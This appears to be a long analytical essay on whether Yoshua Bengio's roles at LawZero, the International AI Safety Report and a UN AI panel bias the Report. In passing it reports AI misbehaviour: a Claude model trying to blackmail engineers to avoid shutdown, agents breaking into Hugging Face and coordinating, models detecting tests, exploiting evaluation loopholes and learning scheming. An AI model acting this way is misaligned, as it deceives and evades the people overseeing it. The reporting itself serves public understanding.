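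Bengio is also one of LawZero's six directors, so he helps oversee an organisation that he co-manages. This is common in nonprofits, and the other five directors can outvote him. Two of the six, Bengio and Pisano, hold posts at Mila.

LawZero's announcements and its biography of Bengio do not mention whether he draws a salary. The biography lists his posts at the university and Mila, as well as a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a research post named after the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Even if he works at LawZero unpaid, he has a considerable professional stake in it, because its staff, computers and budget all serve a line of research that he started.

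### How the Report could help LawZero

Suppose a doctor runs a charity that is developing a vaccine, and also chairs an official review of how dangerous the disease is and how well existing treatments work. An alarming review would make it easier for her charity to raise money, even if she is honest and founded the charity because she knew the disease so well.

Bengio is in a similar position, although no known source shows that it affected anything in the Report. If the Report finds that agents are becoming more dangerous and that current safeguards are weak, governments have more reason to pay for an alternative, and LawZero offers one. His case is in some ways harder than the doctor's, because epidemiologists can count deaths, while researchers who study loss of control have to judge how much a laboratory test reveals about systems that do not exist yet. The more an assessment depends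 on judgement, the more easily a stake in the outcome can affect it without anyone noticing, including the person who holds the stake.

LawZero cites evidence of danger to explain why people should support it. It did so at its launch, and again in September 2026, when it justified the need for new kinds of AI by pointing to "recent incidents of systems crossing safety boundaries". Bengio made the same connection that summer in a TIME article about the Hugging Face attack. The summary on his website says that preventing such attacks requires stronger oversight and new ways of training models, and that LawZero is "actively tackling" the second challenge.

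Ramadori told Patriquin that LawZero's staff would still open champagne if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought its product. He meant that they care more about safety than about sales, and there is no reason to doubt him. But his remark also shows that LawZero's income could depend on other companies' safeguards being weak. Patriquin cites a forecast that annual sales of products for AI trust, risk and security will grow by nearly 500%, to US$21 billion, by 2035.

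The Report's findings could also affect how other scientists regard LawZero's research. In a well-known test by the AI company Anthropic, its model Claude tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. Bengio sees such results as early signs of self-preservation, and his team believes that the usual training methods encourage it. A sceptic could reply that the testers had set up an artificial situation in which blackmail was an obvious move. Scientist AI would look more necessary if the Report's findings supported Bengio's view, but the diagnosis behind its design would look weaker if they supported the sceptic's.

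#### Reasons to think the effect is small

Bengio's Senate testimony shows that he was alarmed about AI long before LawZero existed, so his stake in it cannot have created his opinion. That stake could still make him slower to change his mind, since he would now have to tell his donors, his staff and two governments that the danger was smaller than he had thought.

The governments also had other reasons to pay. In LawZero's September announcement, the Canadian ministers Evan Solomon and Mélanie Joly talked about national independence in AI and good jobs. Their German colleague, Karsten Wildberger, mentioned "potentially uncontrollable autonomous AI agents", which is closer to the Report's subject. None of the three cited the Report. The incidents of 2026 were front-page news and probably helped LawZero's case more than any review of the scientific literature could.

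If the Report concluded that nobody could make advanced AI safe, it would discourage investment in Scientist AI along with every other approach. LawZero would gain most from a finding that the danger is serious, that today's safeguards are poor and that a different kind of AI looks promising. Bengio has become more hopeful about the last point, telling Goldman in January 2026 that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because of his own research. A critic who checks the Report only for exaggerated danger could therefore miss undue optimism about Scientist AI.

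Three of the Report's five publications, the two Key Updates and the second edition, came out after LawZero's launch. The second Key Update deserves particular attention because it reviewed safeguards, a field where LawZero hopes to offer a product. LawZero is less likely to have influenced the first full edition, since the writing was finished six months before the launch.

On 1 July 2026, the UN panel that Bengio co-chairs reported that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to Mila. LawZero announced its mathematical case for Scientist AI the next day. The timing was probably a coincidence, and the panel's 40 experts had their own reasons for that conclusion. The finding was still helpful to LawZero, because an official who read both documents that week would have found a proposed solution to the problem the panel described.

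### Disclosure and the references

The Report lists LawZero among Bengio's affiliations, but a reader unfamiliar with LawZero could not tell from its name that it is developing a safeguard for AI agents or seeking money to do so. They could quickly find the donors' names on LawZero's website, but not how much each gave.

LawZero mentions the chairmanship in its online biography of Bengio but not in its announcements of the launch, the board and the government funding. The board announcement omits it even though it includes a biography of every member. LawZero could have used the title to impress donors, but in these announcements it relied on his Turing Award and his record as the most cited scientist in his field. Some journalists linked LawZero to the report themselves. TRT World ended its article on the launch by mentioning that Bengio had co-written a global safety report that warned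 about autonomous agents.

If Bengio had favoured his own work, the most direct evidence would be in the Report's references and its descriptions of designs like Scientist AI. No known publication counts the works by Bengio or LawZero cited in either full edition. A high count would be hard to interpret, because a review of AI research would naturally cite someone who helped invent modern deep learning. A count would have to separate his early technical papers from his recent work on AI safety, and compare citations of the recent work with those of researchers of similar standing, such as Russell.

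The wording around a citation would matter more than the number of citations. A fair passage on AI without goals would mention that nobody has yet demonstrated the method at the scale of the leading models, include the objection that truthful advice can still be dangerous, and give similar space to competing ideas for making agents safe. Readers could check all of this in the published text without knowing Bengio's motives.

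## The 2026 calls for a slowdown and the UN panel

Bengio began 2026 unusually hopeful because of his research at LawZero. He told Fortune in January that three years earlier he had felt desperate and had no idea how anyone could prevent an AI catastrophe, according to HotNews.ro's *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume*, a Romanian account of the interview. He then became co-chair of a second international assessment of AI, for the United Nations, and by November he wanted companies to stop developing more capable AI.

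### From February to September

When the Report's second edition came out in February, Bengio told Transformer that AI was advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". He did not expect that month's summit in India to produce a treaty, but he thought such meetings helped countries coordinate informally. Speaking as a researcher rather than as Chair, a switch the interviewer noted, he said that an international agreement was in every country's rational interest, as it had been with nuclear risks.

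Bengio became more worried over the following months. He told CBS News in November that he had come to expect serious trouble sooner, first because of the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, and then because of the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In his 9 September TIME essay, *AI Is at a Turning Point* (Bengio, 2026), he warned that the recent incidents were "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control".

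Two days later, in a post on his blog titled *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he proposed an explanation for the incidents. As in LawZero's research, he attributed the misbehaviour to training methods that can give a model unintended goals. He added that agents with overlapping goals have a reason to communicate and coordinate, as the agents in those incidents had done.

If Bengio is right, the misbehaviour will get worse as AI improves, because more capable models will be better at finding ways to cheat. He calls these ideas hypotheses, and a developer could reply that better rewards would fix the problem without a new training method. He proposes effective governance and "a different training framework for AI", which LawZero is trying to build.

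The news agency AFP interviewed Bengio on 15 September and published the interview the next day, when Canada and Germany also announced their funding for LawZero. The Straits Times published the English version as *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*. Bengio called for institutions, treaties and democratic safeguards, and compared the international challenge of AI to that of nuclear weapons. He described the destruction of humanity as "an extreme" possibility and added that the collapse of a banking system would also be very serious.

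The headline is a little stronger than the quotation behind it. In the English text, Bengio said there was a reason that companies "are saying this is going too fast, that we're losing control", so he was at least partly reporting the companies' view. He gave the interview in French, and the wording in La Gazette France's *"On perd le contrôle", met en garde le pionnier de l'IA* is more ambiguous, because the quoted phrase could be either his own judgement or part of what he attributed to the companies. He shared their concern, since he went on to say that people like him had expected this for a long time.

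AFP's French article describes him as arguing for slower development, but the English version includes only the remark behind that description, that society "needs time" to prepare. Neither reports that he demanded a halt.

Bengio had demanded a treaty before, when he addressed the US Senate in 2023, but the politics had since changed. AFP reported that employees had resigned from major AI companies with warnings about threats to human life, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working on a joint standards body. Governments disagreed openly, so anyone who called for a slowdown that month was taking a side. Donald Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", while Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, invited the largest laboratories to discuss how to "pace the frontier".

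### The paper on an intelligence explosion

On 28 September Bengio joined 21 other authors in a much more detailed appeal, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026). The paper considers what might happen once AI systems do most AI research. It defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration in which years of progress take months or less.

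Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Anton Korinek, who is affiliated with both Anthropic and the University of Virginia, are among the authors. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Geoffrey Hinton also took part. Some of the people calling for new rules therefore work at companies that would be subject to them.

The mechanism is a feedback loop. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they in effect give a company a larger research staff, which then builds better AI systems. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a company can use an improved program almost immediately, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. They cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

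The loop could also run out of steam, because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists describe the balance with a quantity called the returns to research effort, or *r*, which compares the growth of the automated workforce with the growing difficulty of its task:

- If *r* is below 1, the difficulty wins and progress fades.
- If *r* equals 1, the two cancel out and progress continues at the same rate.
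- If *r* is above 1, progress speeds up for as long as this remains true.

Chan and colleagues cite estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else limited progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about 18 months.

Those conditions are demanding. Researchers test new ideas by running experiments on computers, and if those experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion. Training a leading model can take three months or more, however capable the researchers are, and some tasks may resist automation. Chan and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call the evidence preliminary and mixed, but they conclude that an explosion is possible and that the stakes justify preparing for one.

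They warn that technology could change faster than society can adapt, that people could lose the ability to oversee AI research, and that a government or company with a lead could escape the usual checks on its power. They ask policymakers to get more information from companies, prepare society for the effects, and develop ways to "pace and constrain" automated research. The options include making further development depend on safety measures, limiting how much AI's abilities may increase in a given period, and being able to pause particular research at data centres.

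These proposals are milder than a halt. Chan and colleagues want governments to be ready to slow AI research, and mostly ask them to "consider" specific measures. They also warn that a government could abuse such powers by holding back every company except its favourite, and that delay has drawbacks too. The text was probably a compromise, since its 22 authors came from rival companies, universities and policy groups, so Bengio may have wanted to go further.

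#### How the paper uses the Report

Chan and colleagues cite the Report's 2026 edition on biological and cyber attacks, job disruption and loss of control. For their most extreme warning, that loss of control could lead to human extinction, they cite both the Report and the 2024 *Science* paper *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. Bengio is the first-named author of both, so they are not fully independent sources, although each had many other contributors.

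Citing the Report in this way is proper, since groups that want regulation may use neutral evidence as freely as groups that oppose it. But some of the same people gathered the evidence and drew the policy conclusions. Six of the 22 authors also appear in the 2026 edition's author list, including Bengio, Hinton and Sören Mindermann, the Report's scientific lead.

The byline does not mention the Report. It lists Bengio under Mila, the Université de Montréal and LawZero, and Mindermann under a Cambridge affiliation. This was more careful than the 2025 red lines call, where Mindermann's only title was his position on the Report.

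### The November interview

Bengio went further in the CBS News interview of 24 November. He said that the urgent task was to "stop this crazy advance toward more and more capable systems", and that the need was greatest in the computing power companies use to train their next models. He said most of the available computing power goes into training future systems, when people could be using it to benefit society with existing systems. In 2023 he had asked senators to register large training runs, but he now seemed to want companies not to start the next ones.

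This demand is broader than the one in the superintelligence statement he signed a year earlier, because it covers any system more capable than current ones, at least while nobody is sure how to control it.

It is also less precise than that statement or the 2023 pause letter. Bengio gave no threshold or duration for a stop and no procedure for enforcing it. He called the right way to slow down "an interesting discussion" that would not happen until people understood the danger. The journalists who introduced the interview described his position both as a call for a slowdown and as a wish for development to stop. They also edited his answers for length, so the interview shows how urgent he considered the matter but is weak evidence of what law he would write.

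Bengio had addressed politicians in his Senate testimony and his SB 1047 letter, but he now urged ordinary people to demand action from their governments and told them the stakes were comparable to those of a war. He also thought AI researchers who cared about humanity and democracy should reconsider their work, and said that even the safety staff at AI companies were in some ways contributing to the race. Two months earlier, he had published a paper with employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. He may see no contradiction between working with people on policy and hoping they will change jobs.

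Bengio said he remained an optimist because people can change course quickly when they see a danger, as they did in the pandemic. LawZero had meanwhile turned to goals it could reach sooner.

| Date in 2026 | Text | Bengio's main point | Title or affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Transformer interview | An international agreement is in every country's interest | Chair for the Report's findings, AI researcher for this opinion |
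| 9 September | TIME essay | Recent incidents are a preview of losing control | His name as author |
| 11 September | Blog post | AI needs effective governance and a new method of training | His name alone |
| 16 September | AFP interview | Society needs time, treaties and safeguards | Professor, Turing Award winner and founder of LawZero |
| 28 September | Chan and colleagues | Governments should be able to pace and constrain automated AI research | Mila, Université de Montréal and LawZero |
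| 24 November | CBS News interview | The advance towards more capable systems must stop | Professor, co-president and scientific director of LawZero |

Bengio's position hardened unevenly. He had already signed two demands for a halt before 2026, and the 28 September paper is more cautious than either. The biggest change was his willingness to call for an immediate stop in his own words, rather than by signing a group statement.

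### The UN's scientific panel

Since March 2026, Bengio has also co-chaired the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who announced the 2025 red lines call. He held both posts when he made all the appeals from September onwards. Bengio had endorsed the red lines call, so both co-chairs had called for international limits on AI before taking up the UN post.

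The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was set up to give every government an independent scientific assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and effects. It is due to report each year in time for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and to write shorter briefs on fast-moving subjects. Its *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July, five days before the first Dialogue opened in Geneva.

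Its scope is much wider than that of the 2026 Report. The seven subjects include the economy, the environment, human rights, democracy, culture and child safety, as well as the technology and its management. In February, a month before he became the UN panel's co-chair, Bengio had cited the panel's work as one reason for narrowing the Report to emerging risks.

The UN panel's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel also found that policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. Bengio had made the first point to Transformer in February and an argument similar to the second in his 2024 essay. The resemblance does not show that he imposed either conclusion, because the panel has 39 other members and many researchers who worry about AI safety would agree with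 both.

The summary on the UN panel's website is calmer in tone than his interviews and does not mention human extinction, which he discussed with AFP eleven weeks later. The argument about timing still favours his side of the policy debate, because a government that accepts it has a reason to act before the evidence is conclusive. Opponents of early regulation would say that laws based on poor evidence can also do lasting harm. Bengio and Ressa issued their own message with the preliminary report, separate from the main text.

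#### Members and their interests

The 40 members come from all five UN regions. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page lists employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. These employees have a more direct interest than Bengio in one way, because they draw salaries from companies that develop or sell AI, but none of them leads the panel.

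The page describes each member in a few lines. It lists Bengio as a professor, co-president of LawZero, founder of Mila and Turing Award winner, but does not mention that he chairs the Report. The omission may mean nothing in descriptions this short, but a government comparing the two assessments would want to know that the same man has led both. Like the Report, the page names LawZero without explaining its work. A short biography also cannot replace a declaration of interests, for him or for the members from industry.

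### One leader for two assessments

A second review adds evidence only to the extent that it is independent of the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful review would report a serious danger 80% of the time if the danger were real and 30% of the time if it were not. An official who starts undecided, at 50%, should be about 73% confident that the danger is real after one review reports it, and about 88% after two independent reviews do. If the second review only repeated the first one's judgement, she should stay at 73%.

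The Report and the UN panel's work are somewhere between these two cases. They share a leader, and a government that reads similar warnings in both may not realise it. If a bank asked for two valuations of a house and later found that the same surveyor had supervised both, it would trust the second less as a check on the first, without accusing the surveyor of dishonesty.

This concern is an inference from Bengio's two posts and would apply to anyone who held both, whatever their opinions. His advocacy makes it more serious because he has taken a strong public position on dangers that both assessments cover. If he tends to overestimate the risk of losing control of AI, for instance, his influence could push both texts in the same direction, and their agreement would make the mistake look like a well-established finding.

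Besides Bengio, only three of the UN panel's members appear in the 2026 Report's author list: Teresa Ludermir of Brazil, Balaraman Ravindran of India and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany. Ressa co-leads the UN panel, whereas Bengio has the final say on the Report under its 2024 rules. But she is an expert on information and human rights rather than computer science, so she may be a stronger check on chapters about democracy than on technical judgements about loss of control.

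Both groups also read the same research. If laboratories publish good evidence that AI systems behave differently when they detect a test, two competent reviews will report it whoever chairs them. Their agreement on such a finding shows little about the chair's influence and adds little to the evidence from the original experiments. His influence would matter more on questions that require judgement, such as how much an artificial test shows about future systems or how much space to give an unlikely disaster.

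There are good reasons to have Bengio lead both the Report and the UN panel. He knows what the Report has already covered, so he can help the panel avoid repeating it, and he has experience getting experts from many countries to agree on a text. Few scientists have comparable standing. The drawback is that neither body can easily act as an outside check on the other. Researchers on the UN panel who thought the Report had exaggerated a danger would have to say so in a document that Bengio also oversees.

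The problem could become more pressing in 2027. The UN panel's next annual report is due before the second Global Dialogue in New York that May. If Bengio chairs a third edition of the Report and it appears in time for the Geneva summit in June, governments could receive two assessments from him within weeks of each other.

Each document could include a sentence about his other post, so that readers at least know not to count the two as fully independent. The UN panel could also ask somebody with no role in either text to compare how they treat disputed risks. Choosing a different Chair for the third edition would be simpler, but the Report would lose the person who has led it from the start.

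## Personal views and the report's text compared

Bengio's letters, posts and interviews give readers a reason to check the Report's text for bias. The most useful document to compare it with is his mid-2024 essay on objections to AI safety, because it took up many of the same questions and he posted it only a month or two after the interim report. The Report separates opinions, Bengio's included, from the evidence in several ways, some more effective than others.

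### Evidence without advice

The neutrality rule meant that the report had to help policymakers without advising them. The first full edition, which the UK government published in January 2025, ends many sections with a "key challenge" for policymakers. In the section on loss of control, the challenge is deciding when to prepare. If the danger is real, officials who wait until it is obvious may have too little time, but preparation has drawbacks and the danger may never materialise. The report calls this the "evidence dilemma" and leaves policymakers to decide how to resolve it.

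The International AI Safety Report also relied on conditional sentences. It stated that if the risk of losing control is substantial, dealing with it will take a lot of advance work. A reader who thinks the risk is negligible can accept that sentence without changing her mind.

The interim report comes closest to Bengio's personal argument at its end, where it invokes the precautionary principle, the idea that a serious enough danger justifies action before the evidence is conclusive. The writers inferred from this principle that people urgently needed to reach agreement and to devote money and effort to studying and reducing the risks. Bengio was responsible for that text, and he rested his own case on the same principle in his essay. The executive summary of the January 2025 edition ends more neutrally, with the statement that much depends on what societies and governments choose to do.

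That edition also comes very close to making a recommendation. After reviewing research on the lasting harm of losing a job, the writers concluded that the findings "underscore the importance of policy measures to support affected workers". But helping displaced workers has never been one of Bengio's main causes, and in a document with dozens of contributors, the sentence looks like an ordinary slip.

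On contested questions, the writers usually reported that some experts think one thing and others think another. On the page where it published Bengio's interim report, the UK government promised that areas of "uncertainty, consensus or dissent" would be visible, and the writers tried to keep that promise with this wording. But "some experts" could mean a tiny minority or a large majority, so the wording can make either side look better supported than it is. For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) used new work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to give more specific scenarios and forecasts, which partly fixes this.

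### Who could object to a draft

In his forewords, Bengio thanked the Expert Advisory Panel for helping to shape the interim report's scope and then commenting on the full draft. He explained in a note at the end of the interim report that he and his colleagues had deliberately excluded private-sector representatives "to avoid conflicts of interest". But fourteen companies reviewed the January 2025 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, whose chief AI scientist had opposed SB 1047 a few months earlier. OpenAI joined the reviewers for the 2026 edition.

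These companies had a commercial reason to object to exaggerated dangers, so their comments helped balance Bengio's alarm, but they could not insist on changes. According to the UK government's page for the 2025 edition by Bengio and colleagues, the Chair and the writers considered all the feedback and included it "where needed".

People who doubt the extreme risks also worked on the text. Arvind Narayanan has been a senior adviser since the interim report, and Sayash Kapoor joined the Writing Group for the January 2025 edition. Deborah Raji, known for her research on harms that AI systems already cause, helped write the first two texts. The list of contributors does not show whose sentences were kept. Still, Kapoor and Narayanan both have a public platform and both returned for the second edition, which they would be unlikely to have done if they thought Bengio was including them only for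 appearances.

### The two dissent notes

The interim report has a page headed "Differing views" for Panel members who still disagreed with the near-final draft. The page contains two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee.

In the first, Seoighe objected that "the general tone of the report is excessively negative". He granted that the report described the future of AI as open, but he feared that readers would conclude humanity's prospects were "bleak" whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might take the work less seriously as a result.

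In the second, he asked for future versions to cover the effects of generative AI on the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes, along with the range of regulatory approaches that could reduce the risks. He also wanted them to discuss human rights assessments done before a system is built or deployed, and called their absence "a significant omission".

Seoighe's first note is the closest thing on record to an official complaint that the Report shares its Chair's leanings. He commented on its tone but neither disputed a finding nor mentioned Bengio's campaigning. In his second note, he raised a separate issue, and following it would have meant writing more about regulation and less about purely technical fixes.

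The January 2025 edition, for which Seoighe was still on the Panel, seems to respond to the first complaint. It adds a key finding under the words "AI does not happen to us". It warns that uncertainty about AI can lead people into fatalism and states that human decisions will determine the outcome.

Neither that edition nor the 2026 one lists a section of differing views in its contents, so any later dissent would have to be in a footnote. The Panel may have been satisfied, or nominees may have preferred to argue in private, since a published dissent puts one government's expert at odds with all the others.

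### Disclaimers and the note on o3

The interim report, the January 2025 edition and the first Key Update by Bengio and colleagues all state that the report "does not represent the views of the Chair". By February 2026 the wording had become "does not necessarily represent". The newer wording is more accurate. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text and plainly agrees with much of it, so the earlier disclaimer was never literally true. Both versions stop a journalist, or Bengio himself, from quoting a sentence of the Report as his personal opinion.

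Bengio wrote one passage of the January 2025 edition himself, a two-page update headed "Chair's note". It describes early test results for a new model, o3, which OpenAI shared after the writers had stopped work on 5 December 2024.

o3 did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio said that many experts, "including myself", had until recently thought one of the reasoning tests was out of reach. He said o3 seemed to benefit from inference scaling, which gives a trained model more computing power for each problem. He took this as a sign that progress might stay fast or even speed up. He also thought the trend "could have profound implications for AI risks", including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

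Bengio also wrote that such a model might help people defend against attacks and malfunctions, and that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew what it could do in the real world. He found no information that confirmed or ruled out major new dangers. The only thing he called urgent was research into the safety of what o3 represented.

The note is a good model for separating the Chair's judgement from his colleagues' work, because the heading and the first person make clear whose judgement it is. It also had a privileged position, since it comes before the key findings and footnotes at five or more points in the findings and the executive summary refer readers back to it, mostly from passages on the pace of progress and the evidence dilemma. No sceptic among the contributors had a similar page. The Chair does not mention in the note whether the Panel saw it before publication. Without it, however,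 the assessment would already have been out of date on its central subject when it was published.

### Loss of control

Bengio's best-known opinions are about loss of control, and the Report's wording on that subject is easy to trace from one text to the next.

The interim report found broad agreement that the systems of 2024 posed no significant risk of this kind. Some experts considered such scenarios implausible for later systems, others considered them likely, and a third group saw them as "low-likelihood risks that deserve consideration due to their high severity". The report called the question "highly contentious" and added that scientists' opinions could not replace research.

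The January 2025 report still described three camps, but the third now saw a "modest-likelihood" risk. Modest is arguably higher than low, and it is closer to what Bengio told US senators in December 2023, when he called catastrophe a distinct possibility and not a remote one. There is no evidence that he chose the word. The writers also had new evidence by then, because a research organisation testing OpenAI's o1 model had found the basic abilities needed for simple "scheming", which means reaching a goal by evading human oversight. The writers described the overall change as modest too.

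#### Reasons for and against worrying

The longer section in the 2025 edition considers separately whether AI systems will become able to undermine human control and whether they would actually do so. A system might undermine control because somebody told it to, or because it is misaligned, meaning it tends to use its abilities in ways that neither its developers nor its users intended.

Bad feedback is one source of misalignment. In one cited experiment, people under time pressure rated an AI system's summaries. The system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less accurate, some with invented quotations that the raters believed were real.

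A system can also learn the wrong lesson from good feedback. Researchers rewarded a system for picking up a coin in a video game, and since the coin was always in the same place, the system learned to go to that place. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it. A more capable system might learn to behave well only while somebody is watching.

The International AI Safety Report presented mixed evidence on whether these problems get worse as AI improves. More capable systems find more ways to exploit mistakes in the feedback. But human feedback has made some kinds of misbehaviour much rarer, and researchers can now use AI to help people judge AI. The report was similarly cautious about mathematical models that predict power-seeking. These models build on the intuition Bengio had given the Senate, that almost any goal is a reason to avoid being switched off. But some of the main models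 assume that a system is equally likely to draw any lesson from its training, which the report explicitly said is wrong.

Some of the evidence had become more worrying by February 2026, when Bengio, Clare and colleagues reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. According to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, the same edition also found that agents could not yet act on their own for long enough to make loss of control real, although the time they could do so was "lengthening rapidly". The article does not mention how experts were divided that year over the likelihood of loss of control.

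#### The "indisputable fact"

In his essay, Bengio calls it a "very simple and indisputable fact" that companies are racing towards AI at or above the level of human experts while nobody knows how to make such AI behave as its developers intend. This is compatible with a report in which experts disagree about nearly everything, because he was writing about the lack of a method, while the three camps disagree about how likely a disaster is. Someone can accept that no method exists and still consider disaster implausible, because researchers may find a method in time or AI of that kind may be many decades away.

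The Report largely supports Bengio's claim that there is no known method for ensuring that advanced AI is safe. The interim report concluded that no existing technique could give quantitative guarantees about the safety of advanced AI, and the 2025 edition added that no current method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs. Bengio's position also falls within the range of views the Report describes. He argued that the stakes are so high that even a low-probability event should demand attention, which is almost word for word the view of the third camp.

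Bengio differed from the report in how he used the evidence. He mentioned signs that AI systems are inclined towards dangerous subgoals such as self-preservation, but left out most of the encouraging findings about feedback. He accepted that somebody might discover a way to control superhuman AI, and wanted a massive collective effort to find it. He also took a side on the evidence dilemma, arguing that anyone who wants to conclude that there is nothing to worry about should need very strong evidence first. The report assigned no such burden to either side.

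He also defended this against the charge that it is a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the loss from being wrong would be infinite. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability, however small, is still infinite, so one would have to act on any threat that somebody could imagine. Bengio replied that a 5% chance, the median estimate in a survey of AI researchers, is not tiny, and that a loss need not be infinite to be unacceptable. The reply is sound as far as it goes, but it depends on how reliable the survey is. Bengio trusted it only "to some extent", roughly as people trust economists' long-term predictions. The interim report contains a stronger version of the same reservation.

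### The pace of progress and open-weight models

Bengio's view on the pace of AI progress is close to the Report's. The interim report found that some experts expected a slowdown, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. Eight months later, the Report gave the range as "slow to extremely rapid". The 2026 report described it as plausible that progress up to 2030 would level off, continue at the same rate or accelerate dramatically.

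Bengio's essay gives much the same range of forecasts as the Report. He wrote that progress could continue as before, or could stall and take decades to reach human level, and that the only rational response was humility. He put more emphasis on rapid progress, arguing that an AI system as good as the best human researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies at once, and that AI might then go from human level to far beyond it within months. He also objected to regulators waiting for more certainty, which is his own view rather than the Report's.

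He differed more from the Report over open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The January 2025 edition listed the benefits of releasing them, such as more research and easier detection of flaws, and the drawbacks, chiefly that nobody can withdraw a model once it is published. It reported broad agreement that the right measure was "marginal" risk, meaning how much a release adds to existing dangers.

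Bengio accepted in 2024 that the benefits of open release probably still outweighed the harms, but he was thinking about later models. He rejected the argument that good people's AI systems would outnumber and defeat those of bad people, because an attacker with a biological weapon could prepare in secret and strike first, and the defenders might not find a cure in time. As in the dispute over SB 1047, he wanted elected governments to decide which models were too dangerous to publish. Instead of open release, he suggested giving trustworthy researchers controlled access and making companies put outsiders on their governing bodies. The Report's summary of the subject includes none of these views.

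| Subject | Interim report, May 2024 | January 2025 edition | February 2026 edition | Bengio's essay, mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Implausible, likely, or a low-likelihood risk worth considering, depending on the expert | The same camps, but the third sees a modest likelihood | Agents cannot yet act alone for long enough, by the Irish Examiner's account, but evade tests more often | Nobody knows how to make such AI behave as intended, so society should take precautions |
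| Pace of progress | Experts expect anything from a slowdown to extremely rapid progress | Slow to extremely rapid | Could level off, continue or accelerate by 2030 | Could stall or continue, and governments should not wait to find out |
| Open-weight models | Not yet a separate topic | Benefits and drawbacks, judged by marginal risk | A section in the chapter on risk management | Probably beneficial for now, but governments should decide about later models |

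Open-weight models became a separate topic only in the full edition, as Bengio mentioned in his foreword. He had argued about them publicly that summer, in his essay and during the dispute over SB 1047. A chair with no opinion might well have added the topic too, because it had become one of the most contested in AI policy. In the 2026 edition, it moved from the chapter on risks to the one on managing them, which if anything makes it look less like a danger in itself. The only outright endorsement of openness near the front of that edition is the opinion of Ashwini Vaishnaw, an Indian minister, who called "responsible openness" essential in a foreword he signed.

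### Speaking as Chair and as a researcher

Bengio's roles as researcher and Chair are harder to keep apart in conversation. When Transformer interviewed him for the launch of the second edition, the journalist twice noted that he was speaking as a researcher and not as Chair. The first time, he was arguing for an international agreement. The second time, he was responding to a question about whether anyone would solve the alignment problem before AI transformed society. "I really don't know," he replied, adding that he was not confident enough to retire and leave the work to others.

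It is sensible to separate Bengio's views from the Report on these points, because the Report does not recommend policies such as a treaty and takes no view on whether researchers will solve alignment in time. It is unclear from the interview whether Bengio asked for the distinction or the journalist added it.

His remark that the ball was now in the policymakers' hands has no such label, and Transformer used a version of it as its headline. He recommended no particular policy, so the remark did not breach neutrality in the narrow sense. But a minister who read the headline would think the Chair expected her to act, while the Report warns that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. His complaint that the media give so little attention to AI and political power is also unlabelled. It comes straight after his remarks on treaties, and a reader cannot tell which role he was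 speaking in.

Bengio's official statements are blander. In a statement on the first Key Update, carried by PR Newswire, he hoped that up-to-date evidence would lead to "proactive and informed governance". For the second, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report quoted him on the need for "clear pathways" to effective risk management. The word "proactive" is weak evidence of advocacy because officials use it so often, though it could be read as favoring early action, a question the evidence dilemma leaves open.

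Journalists can mix Bengio's roles as advocate and Chair even when he does not. The Irish Examiner introduced the Report's findings on oversight by recalling his earlier worry that AI systems were showing signs of self-preservation. A reader would naturally assume that the Report had confirmed this worry.

### Where the essay draws on the Report

The clearest example of mixing Bengio's personal views with the report comes from Bengio himself, in his 2024 essay. He introduces the interim report in the first paragraph and mentions it seven more times while arguing his own case.

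In most of these references, Bengio sends readers to the Report for a survey of the risks, evidence of what AI can do, and research on how systems find loopholes in their instructions. Twice he notes that it also covers disagreement, once over what current systems can do and once over loss of control, which suggests he isn't citing it only to support his own case.

Bengio is less careful when he cites the interim report for "serious arguments supported in the scientific literature" that AI could cause a catastrophe. The report contains both those arguments and the objections to them, so somebody who read only his essay would get a firmer impression than the report gives.

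His most revealing reference to the Report comes in his discussion of treaties, where he argues that a treaty can succeed only if governments see that they have a common interest in it. He says they must truly understand the risks to see this, and that syntheses of the science like "the report" will help. The Chair is describing his neutral assessment as a step towards a policy he supports. He may have believed that honest evidence would persuade governments, as most scientists with a cause do. Still, an official who opposed such a treaty could quote this passage as a reason to read the Report with suspicion, and it would be a better reason than any in the open letters.

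### What the wording leaves uncertain

The comparisons favour Bengio on the whole. The Report left open the questions that he answered in his own name, and where the two agree, most of the literature often supported him. But the Chair has final say over the text and the drafts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether his edits removed bias or added it. A report can also favour one side without recommending anything, through which sources it cites and how much space it gives them.

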